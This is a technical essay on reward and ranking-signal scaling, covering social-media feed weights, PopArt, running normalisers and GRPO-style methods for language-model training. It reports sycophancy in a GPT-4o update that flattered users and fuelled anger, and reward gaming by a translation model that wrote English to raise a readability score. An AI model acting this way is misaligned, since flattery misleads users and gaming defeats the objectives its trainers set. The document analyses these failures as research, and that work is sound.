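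If the average post scores 300, halving its score to 150 puts it below most of its competitors. Halving a score of one billion leaves 500 million, which is still about 1.7 million times the average. Facebook would have had to halve that one-billion score 22 times to bring it below 300. An employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working".

Lower weights would not have solved this problem either. From 2017, Facebook counted an emoji reaction as five likes. Even if a post with a billion points had earned them all from reactions, counting each reaction as one like would still have left the post with 200 million points.

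A fixed penalty can also weaken when scores are less extreme, if they spread out. Suppose scores follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 2. Halving the median post's score moves it down to the 16th percentile. If the scores spread out so that one standard deviation is a factor of 4, halving moves the median post only to the 31st percentile. Fixed boosts have the same problem. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between 2 and 4, and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that the posts' reach could grow by less or more than that.

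According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X now ranks posts whose negative terms outweigh their positive ones below all other posts, regardless of how large the highest scores are. The code does this by compressing negative totals into a narrow band just above zero. This doesn't affect a harmful post whose predicted likes and replies are high enough to keep its total positive.

The Facebook documents describe how large the scores were but don't show whether they had grown. Halving scores may never have worked on the highest-scoring posts, so the case isn't evidence of drift over time. It does show that scores with no upper limit can make a fixed penalty ineffective without the company noticing.

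Merrill and Oremus also cite a 2020 document that lists 429 million "angry" reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes. That year Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes, which made the angry ones worth about 640 million likes, or 1 percent of what likes contributed. In September it cut the angry weight to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Facebook changed other weights at the same time, so the cut to the angry weight may not fully explain these results. But angry reactions were much more frequent on problematic posts, so they counted for more there than the 1 percent average suggests.

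Facebook also tended to give new features very high weights to encourage people to use them. Live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts. A weight like this risks silent reweighting, because the term's contribution grows as the feature becomes popular. According to one document, the live-video weight helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. But the published figures don't show how much of the effect came from growing use and how much from a weight that was too high from the start.

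### The extra reward in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. One update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with other changes such as fresher data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

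The company presents this as an early assessment and doesn't disclose the weights, the number of rewards or the spread of their scores. It also doesn't say what the primary reward measures, or whether it standardises the rewards before adding them. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much influence the primary reward lost, or check whether this loss caused the sycophancy.

A reward can lose influence in this way without any change to its own weight or scale. Suppose the primary reward has a variance of 4, the other rewards together have a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The primary reward accounts for 80 percent of the total variance. Adding one independent reward with a variance of 1 reduces that share to 67 percent, and adding three reduces it to 50 percent. Testing each new reward on its own would show only the drop to 67 percent. This example is hypothetical, since OpenAI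 names only one new reward, but the company does say that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

In this example, the exchange rates between the original rewards stay the same, but an answer can now make up for a poor primary score by scoring well on the new reward. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, training will favour some flattering answers that it would not have favoured before.

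The GPT-4o case therefore closely resembles silent reweighting but is not a pure example of it. OpenAI deliberately added a new term to the formula, but it did not intend the primary reward to lose so much influence and did not recognise the consequences before release.

OpenAI's pre-release tests were poorly suited to finding sycophancy, and none tested for it specifically. The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.

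OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compared models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The new reward came from the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users at the expense of other objectives would probably do well. The test was therefore a poor check on whether training had given users' approval too much weight.

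Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. The company has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

### How often the balance shifts

These cases support different conclusions, and the moderation scores that OpenAI recalibrated in 2024 belong with them as a documented change of units.

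| Case | What it shows | Evidence of a changed balance |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's classifier scores | Change of units | Swings in filtering, but no figures |
| Instagram users' habits | Change in behaviour, which can cause a change of spread | No measured effect on rankings |
| OpenAI's moderation scores | Change of units | No measured effect on customers' systems |
| X's original weights | Exposure to changing base rates | No measured drift |
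| X's weights in 2026 | Deliberate reweighting | New exchange rates between predictions, but an unknown effect on real objectives |
| X's mutual-follow data | Missing signal | Fewer friends in replies, according to X |
| Facebook's highest scores | Exposure only | Ineffective penalties, but no measured change over time |
| GPT-4o | Added term | OpenAI's own assessment, without figures |

Signal sizes probably change routinely in large systems that depend on learned models and human behaviour. Instagram's engineers moved two production systems to percentiles because of such changes, which they would be unlikely to do if the changes were rare. How often these changes reverse important decisions is unknown and cannot be estimated even roughly from these cases.

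Regular retuning may limit the damage. X changed its "not interested" weight four times between August and December 2026. Instagram regularly uses A/B tests to tune its ranking formula, and YouTube and Pinterest also retune theirs. If inflated likes make the feed worse on a metric that the company tracks, engineers can correct the weights without learning the cause. But retuning protects only the objectives that engineers measure. In the GPT-4o case, the A/B test measured approval but not sycophancy, so its results encouraged OpenAI to release the model.

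The public cases are also a poor sample. The Facebook figures became public only because the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents (Nieman Lab, 2021), and OpenAI published its account after withdrawing a model that millions of people could try. A slow shift in post rankings, or in the answers to an uncommon kind of question, would be much less likely to attract attention. But companies also have little reason to write about updates that changed nothing important, so the published failures can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

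Outsiders have limited means of detecting such a shift in a deployed system. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called X's January 2026 code release "redacted" and objected that it gave only the appearance of allowing an audit (Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026)). The fuller August release included production weights and the code that trains the ranking model, which is enough to calculate exchange rates between predicted actions. Calculating effective weights also requires the model's predictions for a representative sample of real posts, but Antipov reports that X supplied synthetic data for experiments. A company with its own logs could do much better by scoring the same posts before and after each model update and counting the pairs that change order.

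## PopArt and running reward statistics

X's engineers changed their ranking weights by hand. Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning more often let the training program correct for scale, by dividing rewards, returns or advantages by a measure of their past size. That measure usually comes from *running statistics*, a mean and standard deviation that the program updates continually from new data. PopArt, the best-known method of this kind, was designed to keep learning stable when returns grow by orders of magnitude, and it largely succeeds. Whether it also keeps several objectives in balance depends on what it normalises and how fast it adapts.

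### How PopArt works

An agent's value network learns by comparing its predictions with target returns, and larger errors produce larger corrections. van Hasselt and colleagues show that doubling the targets quadruples the corrections to the network's lower layers. A learning rate that suits returns of about 1 is therefore far too high for returns of 1,000. In PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets", the network predicts standardised returns, and the program converts these predictions back to the original scale.

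When a return G arrives, PopArt first updates a running mean m and a running average v of the squared returns. A step size b, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new return counts:

new m = (1 − b) × m + b × G

new v = (1 − b) × v + b × G²

The standard deviation s is the square root of v − m². Suppose m is 10, s is 5 (so v is 125) and b is 0.2, which is far larger than usual but keeps the numbers simple. A return of 20 raises m to 12 and v to 180, so s becomes √(180 − 144) = 6. The standardised target is (20 − 12)/6 = 1.33.

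The same m and s convert the network's outputs back into returns. If the last layer multiplies a feature h by a weight w and adds an offset, the prediction is s × (w × h + offset) + m. Changing m and s alone would shift every prediction, including those for situations unrelated to the new return. PopArt cancels the shift by changing the last layer at the same moment:

new w = s × w / new s

new offset = (s × offset + m − new m) / new s

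With a weight of 0.6 and an offset of 0.4, the new weight is 5 × 0.6/6 = 0.5 and the new offset is (2 + 10 − 12)/6 = 0.

| | Before | After, with PopArt | After, with the old last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 10 and 5 | 12 and 6 | 12 and 6 |
| Weight and offset | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Prediction when h = 1 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Prediction when h = 3 | 21 | 21 | 25.2 |

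The ordinary learning step follows, and it alone changes the predictions.

Another benefit of updating the statistics first is that the standardised target stays bounded. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that its absolute value cannexceed √((1 − b)/b), whatever the return. The limit is about 100 for b = 0.0001 and 58 for b = 0.0003.

### The Atari experiments

van Hasselt and colleagues first tested the method on a simple prediction problem. A network had to convert binary numbers below 1,024 into ordinary ones, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Without normalisation, the network needed such a small learning rate to survive the large targets that it barely improved between them. Standardising the targets without adjusting the last layer allowed faster learning, but errors on the small numbers jumped after each large one. PopArt avoided both problems, and worked best with a step size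 of about 0.3, compared with 0.0001 for the version that left the last layer alone.

They then trained agents on 57 Atari games. Earlier agents had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which limits the scale but changes the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost is worth at least 100 points and a pellet 25, but clipping gives both the same reward. An agent trained with PopArt instead of clipping learned to hunt ghosts. Across the 57 games, PopArt scored at least as well as clipping on 32, and the median difference was close to zero. On some games the unclipped rewards led to worse play. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent rushed to shoot a mothership for a large immediate reward, while the clipped agent scored more in the long run by shooting at everything.

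In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one network to play all 57 games. Games with large returns would normally dominate its training. In Crazy Climber the running mean exceeded 2,500, while in Bowling it never passed 15. The researchers therefore gave each game its own value output, mean and standard deviation, and divided each game's advantages by that standard deviation before updating the shared policy. The policy received no label for the game it was playing.

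The table gives scores on a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is a human player's result. The Atari figures are medians across games. The DeepMind Lab figures are averages across 30 three-dimensional tasks, with each task's score capped at 100 percent.

| | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
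| DeepMind Lab, test levels | 58.4% | 72.8% |

Separate value outputs also give the network more capacity, so Hessel and colleagues trained a control agent with separate outputs but no normalisation. It performed slightly worse than the original agent, which is good evidence that the normalisation produced the gain.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested PopArt on Catch, a small game with a paddle and a ball. When Luo multiplied all the rewards by 1,000, a standard agent's normalised score was 0.002, and the same agent with PopArt scored 0.996. When Luo divided the rewards by 1,000 instead, both agents scored close to zero. This implementation of PopArt therefore failed to correct for small rewards, although the method's formulas treat large and small scales alike.

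### What the normaliser divides

These experiments measured how well agents learn, and each game has a single score. When a system adds up several terms, a normaliser's effect on their balance depends on where the developers apply it.

In the running example, the new model triples the spread of helpfulness scores, which raises the total's standard deviation from √2 = 1.41 to √10 = 3.16. A single normaliser on the total divides both terms by that number, so its output still has a standard deviation of 1 and would look steady on a chart. But the standard deviation of safety's part of that output has shrunk from 0.71 to 0.32, and helpfulness still outweighs safety by three to one. PopArt on the total return has the same limitation, because its normalised advantage is the ordinary advantage divided by s.

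Normalising the total reward does protect the balance between that total and any term the developers add afterwards. DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly by imagining the results of its actions, receives a bonus for varied behaviour with a fixed weight of 0.0003. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) scale the agent's returns so that an arbitrary change in the size of the rewards does not alter how much it explores. A penalty for departing from a reference model could benefit in the same way, provided that the developers subtract it after normalising the reward.

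Hessel and colleagues used one normaliser per task. This evens out how much each task shapes the shared network, but all the rewards within a task still share a divisor. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design to train simulated cars, pedestrians and cyclists together. Each type of road user has its own rewards, value output and PopArt statistics, and the program also standardises advantages separately for each type. A car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian, and normalisation preserves that factor of two because both penalties are part of the car's return. But if the designers doubled every pedestrian reward to give pedestrians more influence on the shared network, the normaliser would cancel the change.

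SHRED scored 0.631 on a benchmark of realistic traffic, compared with 0.604 for a version that treated all road users alike. The two versions also differed in their rewards, dynamics and policy components, so the comparison does not measure what normalisation contributed.

To reset the balance between the terms themselves, each term needs its own normaliser before the sum. Several recent robots learn this way. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) divides the rewards for getting up off the ground into four groups, covering the task, the style of movement, regularisation (which discourages undesirable motion) and staying upright afterwards. Each group has its own value network, or *critic*, and therefore its own advantage. The program standardises each advantage with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of data, multiplies it by the group's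 weight and adds up the results. (Developers of language models do something similar within groups of sampled answers.)

*Embrace Collisions* (2025) uses three critics for a humanoid that touches the ground with its whole body, and *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) uses separate critics for the pushing and gliding phases of a skateboarding robot. *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (2023) used the same idea earlier, treating each objective as a separate task with a fixed importance because tuning the weights of conflicting rewards by hand had proved difficult.

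The table shows the running example after helpfulness scores triple and the running statistics have adjusted to the new scale. In the third row, both terms belong to the same task.

| Normaliser | Spread of helpfulness | Spread of safety | Safety given up for one old unit of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| On the total | 0.95 | 0.32 | 3 |
| One per task | 0.95 | 0.32 | 3 |
| One per term | 1 | 1 | 1 |

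Only the last design undoes the change of units. It would make the same correction if users' requests had become more varied, but then one old unit of helpfulness would offset only a third of a unit of safety. Most of the robots also normalise groups of rewards, so the rewards inside a group can still drift relative to one another.

Little direct evidence shows how much separate critics improve behaviour. *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026) compares one critic with two on a humanoid that walks and reaches for objects. The robot completed 65.2 percent of its reaches with two critics and 53.8 percent with one. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the runs differed in their reward weights, curriculum and update rule as well as the number of critics.

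### How long the correction takes

A running normaliser corrects a change only after it has seen enough new data. Suppose the assistant has a separate PopArt normaliser for each term, with b = 0.0003, the value that Hessel and colleagues used without tuning. If helpfulness has a mean of 0 and its standard deviation jumps from 1 to 3, the estimated variance after t updates is on average

9 − 8 × 0.9997ᵗ

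The normaliser divides by the square root of this number when it should divide by 3.

| Updates since the jump | Estimated standard deviation | Helpfulness too large by a factor of | Helpfulness's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 3,333 | 2.46 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 2.93 | 1.02 | 51% |

In Hessel and colleagues' system, each update used the average over 100 steps of play, so 3,333 updates would take about 333,000 steps in the game being played. During that time, the policy trains as if helpfulness had a higher weight. Training after the estimate catches up may pull the policy back, but the normaliser does not reverse what the policy has already learned. If a developer releases the model before the estimate catches up, it will have the wrong balance between objectives.

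Recovery takes longer when a signal shrinks than when it grows. If the standard deviation falls from 3 to 1, the old large values dominate the estimated variance, and after 3,333 updates the normalized signal is still half its proper size. It takes nearly 12,000 updates to come within 10 percent, compared with about 5,400 after a rise.

A larger b shortens the delay. With b = 0.01, the inflation would fall to 1.2 after 100 updates, but a few unusual returns could swing the estimate. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a related problem when applying DreamerV3's scaling to another training algorithm, PPO. DreamerV3's default corresponds to b = 0.01. In some control tasks, statistics that adapted too quickly could let returns decline smoothly to zero, so the researchers cut b to 0.005 for those tasks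 and to 0.001 for Atari.

### Running statistics in common libraries

Many developers scale rewards with the *NormalizeReward* wrapper from Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments for reinforcement learning. The wrapper keeps a running total of rewards, multiplying the old total by 0.99 at each step before adding the new reward. It tracks the standard deviation of this total and divides each reward by it, without subtracting a mean or clipping anything. The wrapper receives only one reward per step, so if that reward is a sum of several terms, their ratio can still drift.

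The *RunningMeanStd* code that an earlier Gymnasium module uses for these statistics weights every past sample equally, so the delay grows with the length of the run. If the standard deviation triples after one million samples, the wrapper needs about 1.9 million more before the inflation falls to 1.2. If it triples after ten million, the wrapper needs about 19 million more. PopArt with b = 0.0003 needs about 3,600 updates regardless of the run's length.

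Gymnasium's documentation warns that the scaling will be wrong if the wrapper is new or the policy has changed recently. In its example, a new wrapper runs for 100 steps of random play in a car-driving task and multiplies the average reward by 4.8 but the standard deviation by 9.6. A constant divisor would have changed both by the same factor, so the divisor must have changed considerably during those steps. A restart alone can therefore change the reward scale if the developers don't save the statistics. PyTorch's *RunningMeanStd* avoids this by including them in the model's saved state.

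Turning off the wrapper's *update_running_mean* switch freezes the statistics, and Gymnasium suggests doing this during evaluation. Rewards from different evaluations then have the same scale, but the wrapper no longer adapts if the reward's units change.

Xia and Li (2025), in *K-Score*, criticise all-history averages for lagging behind the current reward scale and propose a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity from noisy observations. The filter estimates the average return, and the program divides by the square root of the filter's uncertainty about that average. This can follow a shift in the average quickly, but it is less suited to a change in spread. In the simpler version, the uncertainty settles at a value that depends only on two preset noise levels, so a threefold increase in spread would leave the divisor unchanged. The adaptive version estimates the variance of one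 noise source from the data. By Xia and Li's own approximation, a ninefold rise in that variance would triple the uncertainty and increase the divisor only by a factor of 1.7. The method sped up learning in tests on two small control tasks.

### Rare, large penalties

Scaling methods differ most in how they treat rare, severe penalties, which many designers would use to represent serious safety failures. Suppose a signal follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then a single value of −1,000 arrives.

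Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 turns the penalty into −1. The agent then loses no more for a disaster than for a minor fault, which changes their relative weight by a factor of 1,000. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Return-based Scaling* that clipping hides large rewards from agents and makes some games, such as Skiing, impossible to solve. Clipping still works well on Atari as a whole, probably because most of the games award points for doing many similar things. Sullivan and colleagues found that DreamerV3's methods did not improve PPO on Atari when rewards were clipped, but did recover most of the performance that PPO lost without clipping.

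When a penalty of −1,000 arrives, PopArt with b = 0.0003 raises its estimated standard deviation from 1 to about 17, and the standardised penalty is −58. Ordinary values shrink by the same factor of 17, so the penalty is still 1,000 times as large as a value of 1. After 10,000 more updates without a penalty, ordinary values are still about four times too small, and the agent learns more slowly from them. Hessel and colleagues' program updated its statistics after each learning step, so the first penalty would enter that step at its full −1,000.

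In the game Asterix, the score counter resets at one million points, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that PopArt's scale jumped after these resets and that the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly.

Their alternative, return-based scaling, divides each prediction error by σ, where

σ² = variance of rewards + variance of the discount × average squared return

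The discount is the factor by which the agent reduces later rewards, and it varies because it drops to zero at the end of an episode. The statistics cover all the data the agent has ever seen, so a single event hardly moves them late in training. As a safeguard, the program also calculates σ for the current batch and uses the larger of the two. In a batch of 1,000 steps, the variance of the rewards alone would give a divisor of about 32. This reduces the penalty to a magnitude of 32 or less and shrinks the other values by the same factor, but only for that batch.

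On Asterix, return-based scaling kept the agent's learning stable. Across 57 games, it made no meaningful difference to an agent with one value output, but greatly improved an agent with ten outputs that differed in their discounts and in whether they used clipped rewards. With ten outputs, PopArt did almost as well by some measures, but its median score was much lower. Schaul and colleagues ran each game only once. Return-based scaling also relies on all past data, so like Gymnasium's statistics, it takes a long time to adjust if the scale changes permanently.

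DreamerV3 measures scale by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns in each batch, which leaves out the extremes. It smooths this gap over time and divides returns by the result or by 1, whichever is larger. For a bell curve the gap is about 3.3 standard deviations, so the penalty becomes about −300. Ordinary values keep the size they had before, because one extreme return in a large batch does not move either percentile. The method protects less well against penalties that recur, because each return includes later rewards. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, a penalty still counts at half its size in the return from 231 steps earlier, so one penalty every 1,000 steps would affect far more than 5 percent of returns.

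Because DreamerV3's minimum divisor is 1, it never enlarges small returns. Hafner and colleagues note that when rewards are sparse, their standard deviation can be close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies noise. Hessel and colleagues' program also had a minimum, but it was 0.0001, which would allow values to be enlarged 10,000-fold. For the value network, DreamerV3 uses a separate method. It compresses large numbers with a logarithm, so that −1,000 becomes about −6.9, and reverses the compression when it reads out a prediction.

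The successor, Dreamer 4, does not scale returns. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how its policy learns only from whether each advantage is positive or negative. An outcome 1,000 points worse than expected has the same direct influence as one 0.1 points worse. The size still matters indirectly because it affects the value estimates, which determine which outcomes count as worse than expected. The agent adds up all rewards before taking the sign, so a term that has tripled in size can still determine the sign.

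| Method | Size of the −1,000 penalty | Effect on ordinary values |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to ±1 | −1 | Those beyond ±1 are cut off |
| PopArt, b = 0.0003, statistics first | −58 | 17 times smaller, and still 4 times smaller after 10,000 updates |
| Return-based scaling, batch of 1,000 | −32 or less | At least 32 times smaller, for one batch |
| Percentile scaling | About −300 | No change |
| Sign of the advantage only | Same as any other negative | Only the sign remains |

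A penalty with its own normaliser loses its original scale. The earlier penalty for dangerous instructions applied to one answer in 10,000, so its standard deviation is a hundredth of its size. Standardising turns it into −100 whether the designers set it at −10 or −1,000, and they can restore its severity only through the weight they apply afterwards. The standardised penalty also depends on how often the failure occurs. If training makes the failure a hundred times rarer, each remaining case counts ten times as much once the running statistics have adjusted.

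The robot designs calculate their statistics from one batch at a time, which makes rare penalties even harder to handle. If a batch contains no failures, the remaining differences in the penalty term's advantage are mostly errors in the critic's predictions, and standardising scales them up to the term's full weight. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) gives a robot's foot-contact rewards their own critic because they are sparser than its other rewards, and adds up the normalised advantages of all three critics. But foot contacts recur with every stride, so these rewards still appear far more often than a serious safety failure would.

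## Normalising each reward separately in language-model training

PopArt and the robot designs calculate their statistics from many steps of experience, whereas developers of language models usually use a handful of answers to the same prompt. The most common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), adds up the rewards and then standardises the total, so the balance between rewards still depends on their scales. Several newer methods standardise each reward before adding them together. This removes the effect of a change of units, but it can magnify noise until it counts as much as a real difference in quality. The evidence comes from training experiments, mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which show how these effects arise but not how often they occur after deployment.

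### How GRPO weights its rewards

GRPO does not use a value function. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, typically between 4 and 16, and the program adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's totals to get the answer's advantage. If four answers have totals of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the average is 2, the standard deviation is 1.22, and the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

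Ichihara and colleagues prove that, in a very large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Cᵢ) / (σᵢ × σ)

where σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Cᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. For uncorrelated rewards this is simply σᵢ/σ. In the running example, once the new helpfulness model has tripled the spread of its scores, the correlation is 3/3.16 = 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.32 for safety. The squares of these numbers are the familiar effective weights of 90 and 10 percent.

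Their remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results. With K uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 if there are two. Tripling the helpfulness scores now has no effect. The correction is immediate because the statistics come from the current group, whereas PopArt needs thousands of updates. However, each new reward automatically dilutes the others. For example, adding a third uncorrelated reward lowers the correlations from 0.71 to 0.58. OpenAI suspects that this kind of dilution occurred in the GPT-4o case.

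### The bandit and translation experiments

Ichihara and colleagues first tested the method on a 50-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of 50 options and learns which gives the highest reward. Each option had a true value, which three rewards measured with random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second, so that the two partly conflicted. MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO, which learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

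This test involves no real trade-off, because all three rewards favour the same options on average. MO-GRPO does better because it reduces the noise. While the agent still picks at random, the noise in the plain sum of the rewards is about three times as large as the true differences between options. Standardising each reward reduces the noise to less than half the size of those differences.

The translation experiment does involve a trade-off. Three small models learned to translate from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (a learned score called BLEURT) and another for readability. GPT-4o-mini then compared each model's translations from before and after training.

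| Model | Method | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the model before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | Before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | Before training | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
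| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

Under GRPO, the Llama model learned to raise its readability score by writing simple English instead of Japanese, much as it avoided Chinese in the other translation test. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO and standardising with frozen statistics both prevented the switch to English.

The Qwen result is harder to interpret because MO-GRPO won 88.8 percent of comparisons even though neither reward had risen by more than 0.01. The judge must have responded to something the rewards do not measure. The win rates support MO-GRPO as a training method, but they do not isolate the balance between accuracy and readability.

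### Equal influence as a choice of weights

MO-GRPO gives all rewards the same influence, which is right only if the designers want them weighted equally. Ichihara and colleagues also trained models to follow instructions, using a quality score that tends to favour long answers and a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Qwen model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when two important rewards conflict, but a developer who cared mainly about quality would prefer GRPO's result.

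They acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, and suggest multiplying each standardised reward by a chosen weight. But the trade-off between rewards still varies from prompt to prompt. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that a reward's real weight is then its chosen weight divided by its standard deviation for that prompt.

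Suppose helpfulness and safety both have a weight of 1, and helpfulness always has a standard deviation of 1. Answers to a medical question differ widely in safety, with a standard deviation of 2, so one point of safety is worth half a point of helpfulness. Answers to a question about a recipe hardly differ in safety, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so one point of safety is worth ten points of helpfulness. With this method, a point of safety therefore counts least where safety varies most. That seems backwards if a point represents the same amount of harm everywhere. Plain GRPO keeps the relative value of the two rewards the same for every prompt.

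### GDPO and the loss of detail

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) arrived at nearly the same method from a different starting point in *GDPO*. Their example has two answers per prompt and two pass/fail rewards. For one prompt, answer A earns neither reward and B earns one. For another, A earns neither and B earns both. GRPO divides by the spread of the total rewards, so it assigns A an advantage of −0.71 and B an advantage of 0.71 for both prompts. GDPO standardises each reward separately, so B gets 0.71 for the first prompt and 1.41 for the second. It then divides all the advantages in a batch by the same number, which does not change the balance between rewards.

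The example is about how strongly one prompt counts compared with another, and GDPO does keep that information. But with equal weights, GDPO would not separate three answers that each earn exactly one of two rewards, although Liu and colleagues argue that it would. Each answer earns one reward and misses the other, so its two standardised rewards are equal and opposite. They cancel, leaving no difference between the answers, as in GRPO.

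In tool-calling experiments, training with GDPO instead of GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 39.2 to 40.9 percent. All figures are averages of five training runs.

The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and less accurate in four. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15, perhaps partly because it gives more weight to a requirement that nearly every answer meets. If 15 of 16 answers are short enough and 8 are correct, exceeding the length limit lowers an answer's normalised score about twice as much as being wrong does. This weighting does not explain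 the gains in accuracy.

Other researchers have not found that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. In tool-calling tests by Olaleye et al., GRPO matched or slightly beat GDPO on new prompts with two or four rewards, but GDPO did better with three. In tests by He et al., GDPO beat GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on a 3-billion-parameter model it scored 35.6 percent to GRPO's 36.3 percent.

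### Rewards that depend on other rewards

Liu and colleagues also tried to protect accuracy by giving length a smaller weight. With either method, the models learned to satisfy the length limit within about the first 100 of 500 training steps, while accuracy dropped. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to the share of overlong answers, and only a cut to 0.25 clearly increased it. If one objective is much easier than another, a moderate change in weights may not stop the model from optimising the easy one first.

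A *conditional reward*, which gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct, worked better. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
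| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward made both methods more accurate but also led to more overlong answers. Only GDPO with the conditional reward was more accurate than the original model.

Under a plain sum with equal weights, a correct but overlong answer and a short wrong one each score 1. Under the conditional reward, the correct answer still scores 1, but the wrong one scores 0 because it cannot earn the length reward. This would remain true even if the length reward tripled. Such conditions therefore limit the harm from silent reweighting. They work less well if the more important reward is a learned score, because a new scoring model can change which answers pass the threshold.

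*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, also recommends giving secondary rewards only for correct answers. Its logs list four failed variants of separate normalisation, none of which beat a single reward built around correctness. One of the four also made rewards conditional, but it ran out of memory without learning anything, so the logs are weak evidence for the recommendation.

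### When standardising magnifies noise

Standardising each reward separately amplifies noise once a reward has saturated. The reward's standard deviation is then tiny, so dividing by it makes the leftover noise as large as any other signal.

He and colleagues illustrate this with another set of four answers. The first reward is saturated and varies only by noise of up to 0.05, while the second has begun to distinguish one answer from the rest. The table uses rewards that reproduce their standardised values.

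| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated reward | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reward still being learned | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Saturated reward, standardised | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Other reward, standardised | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
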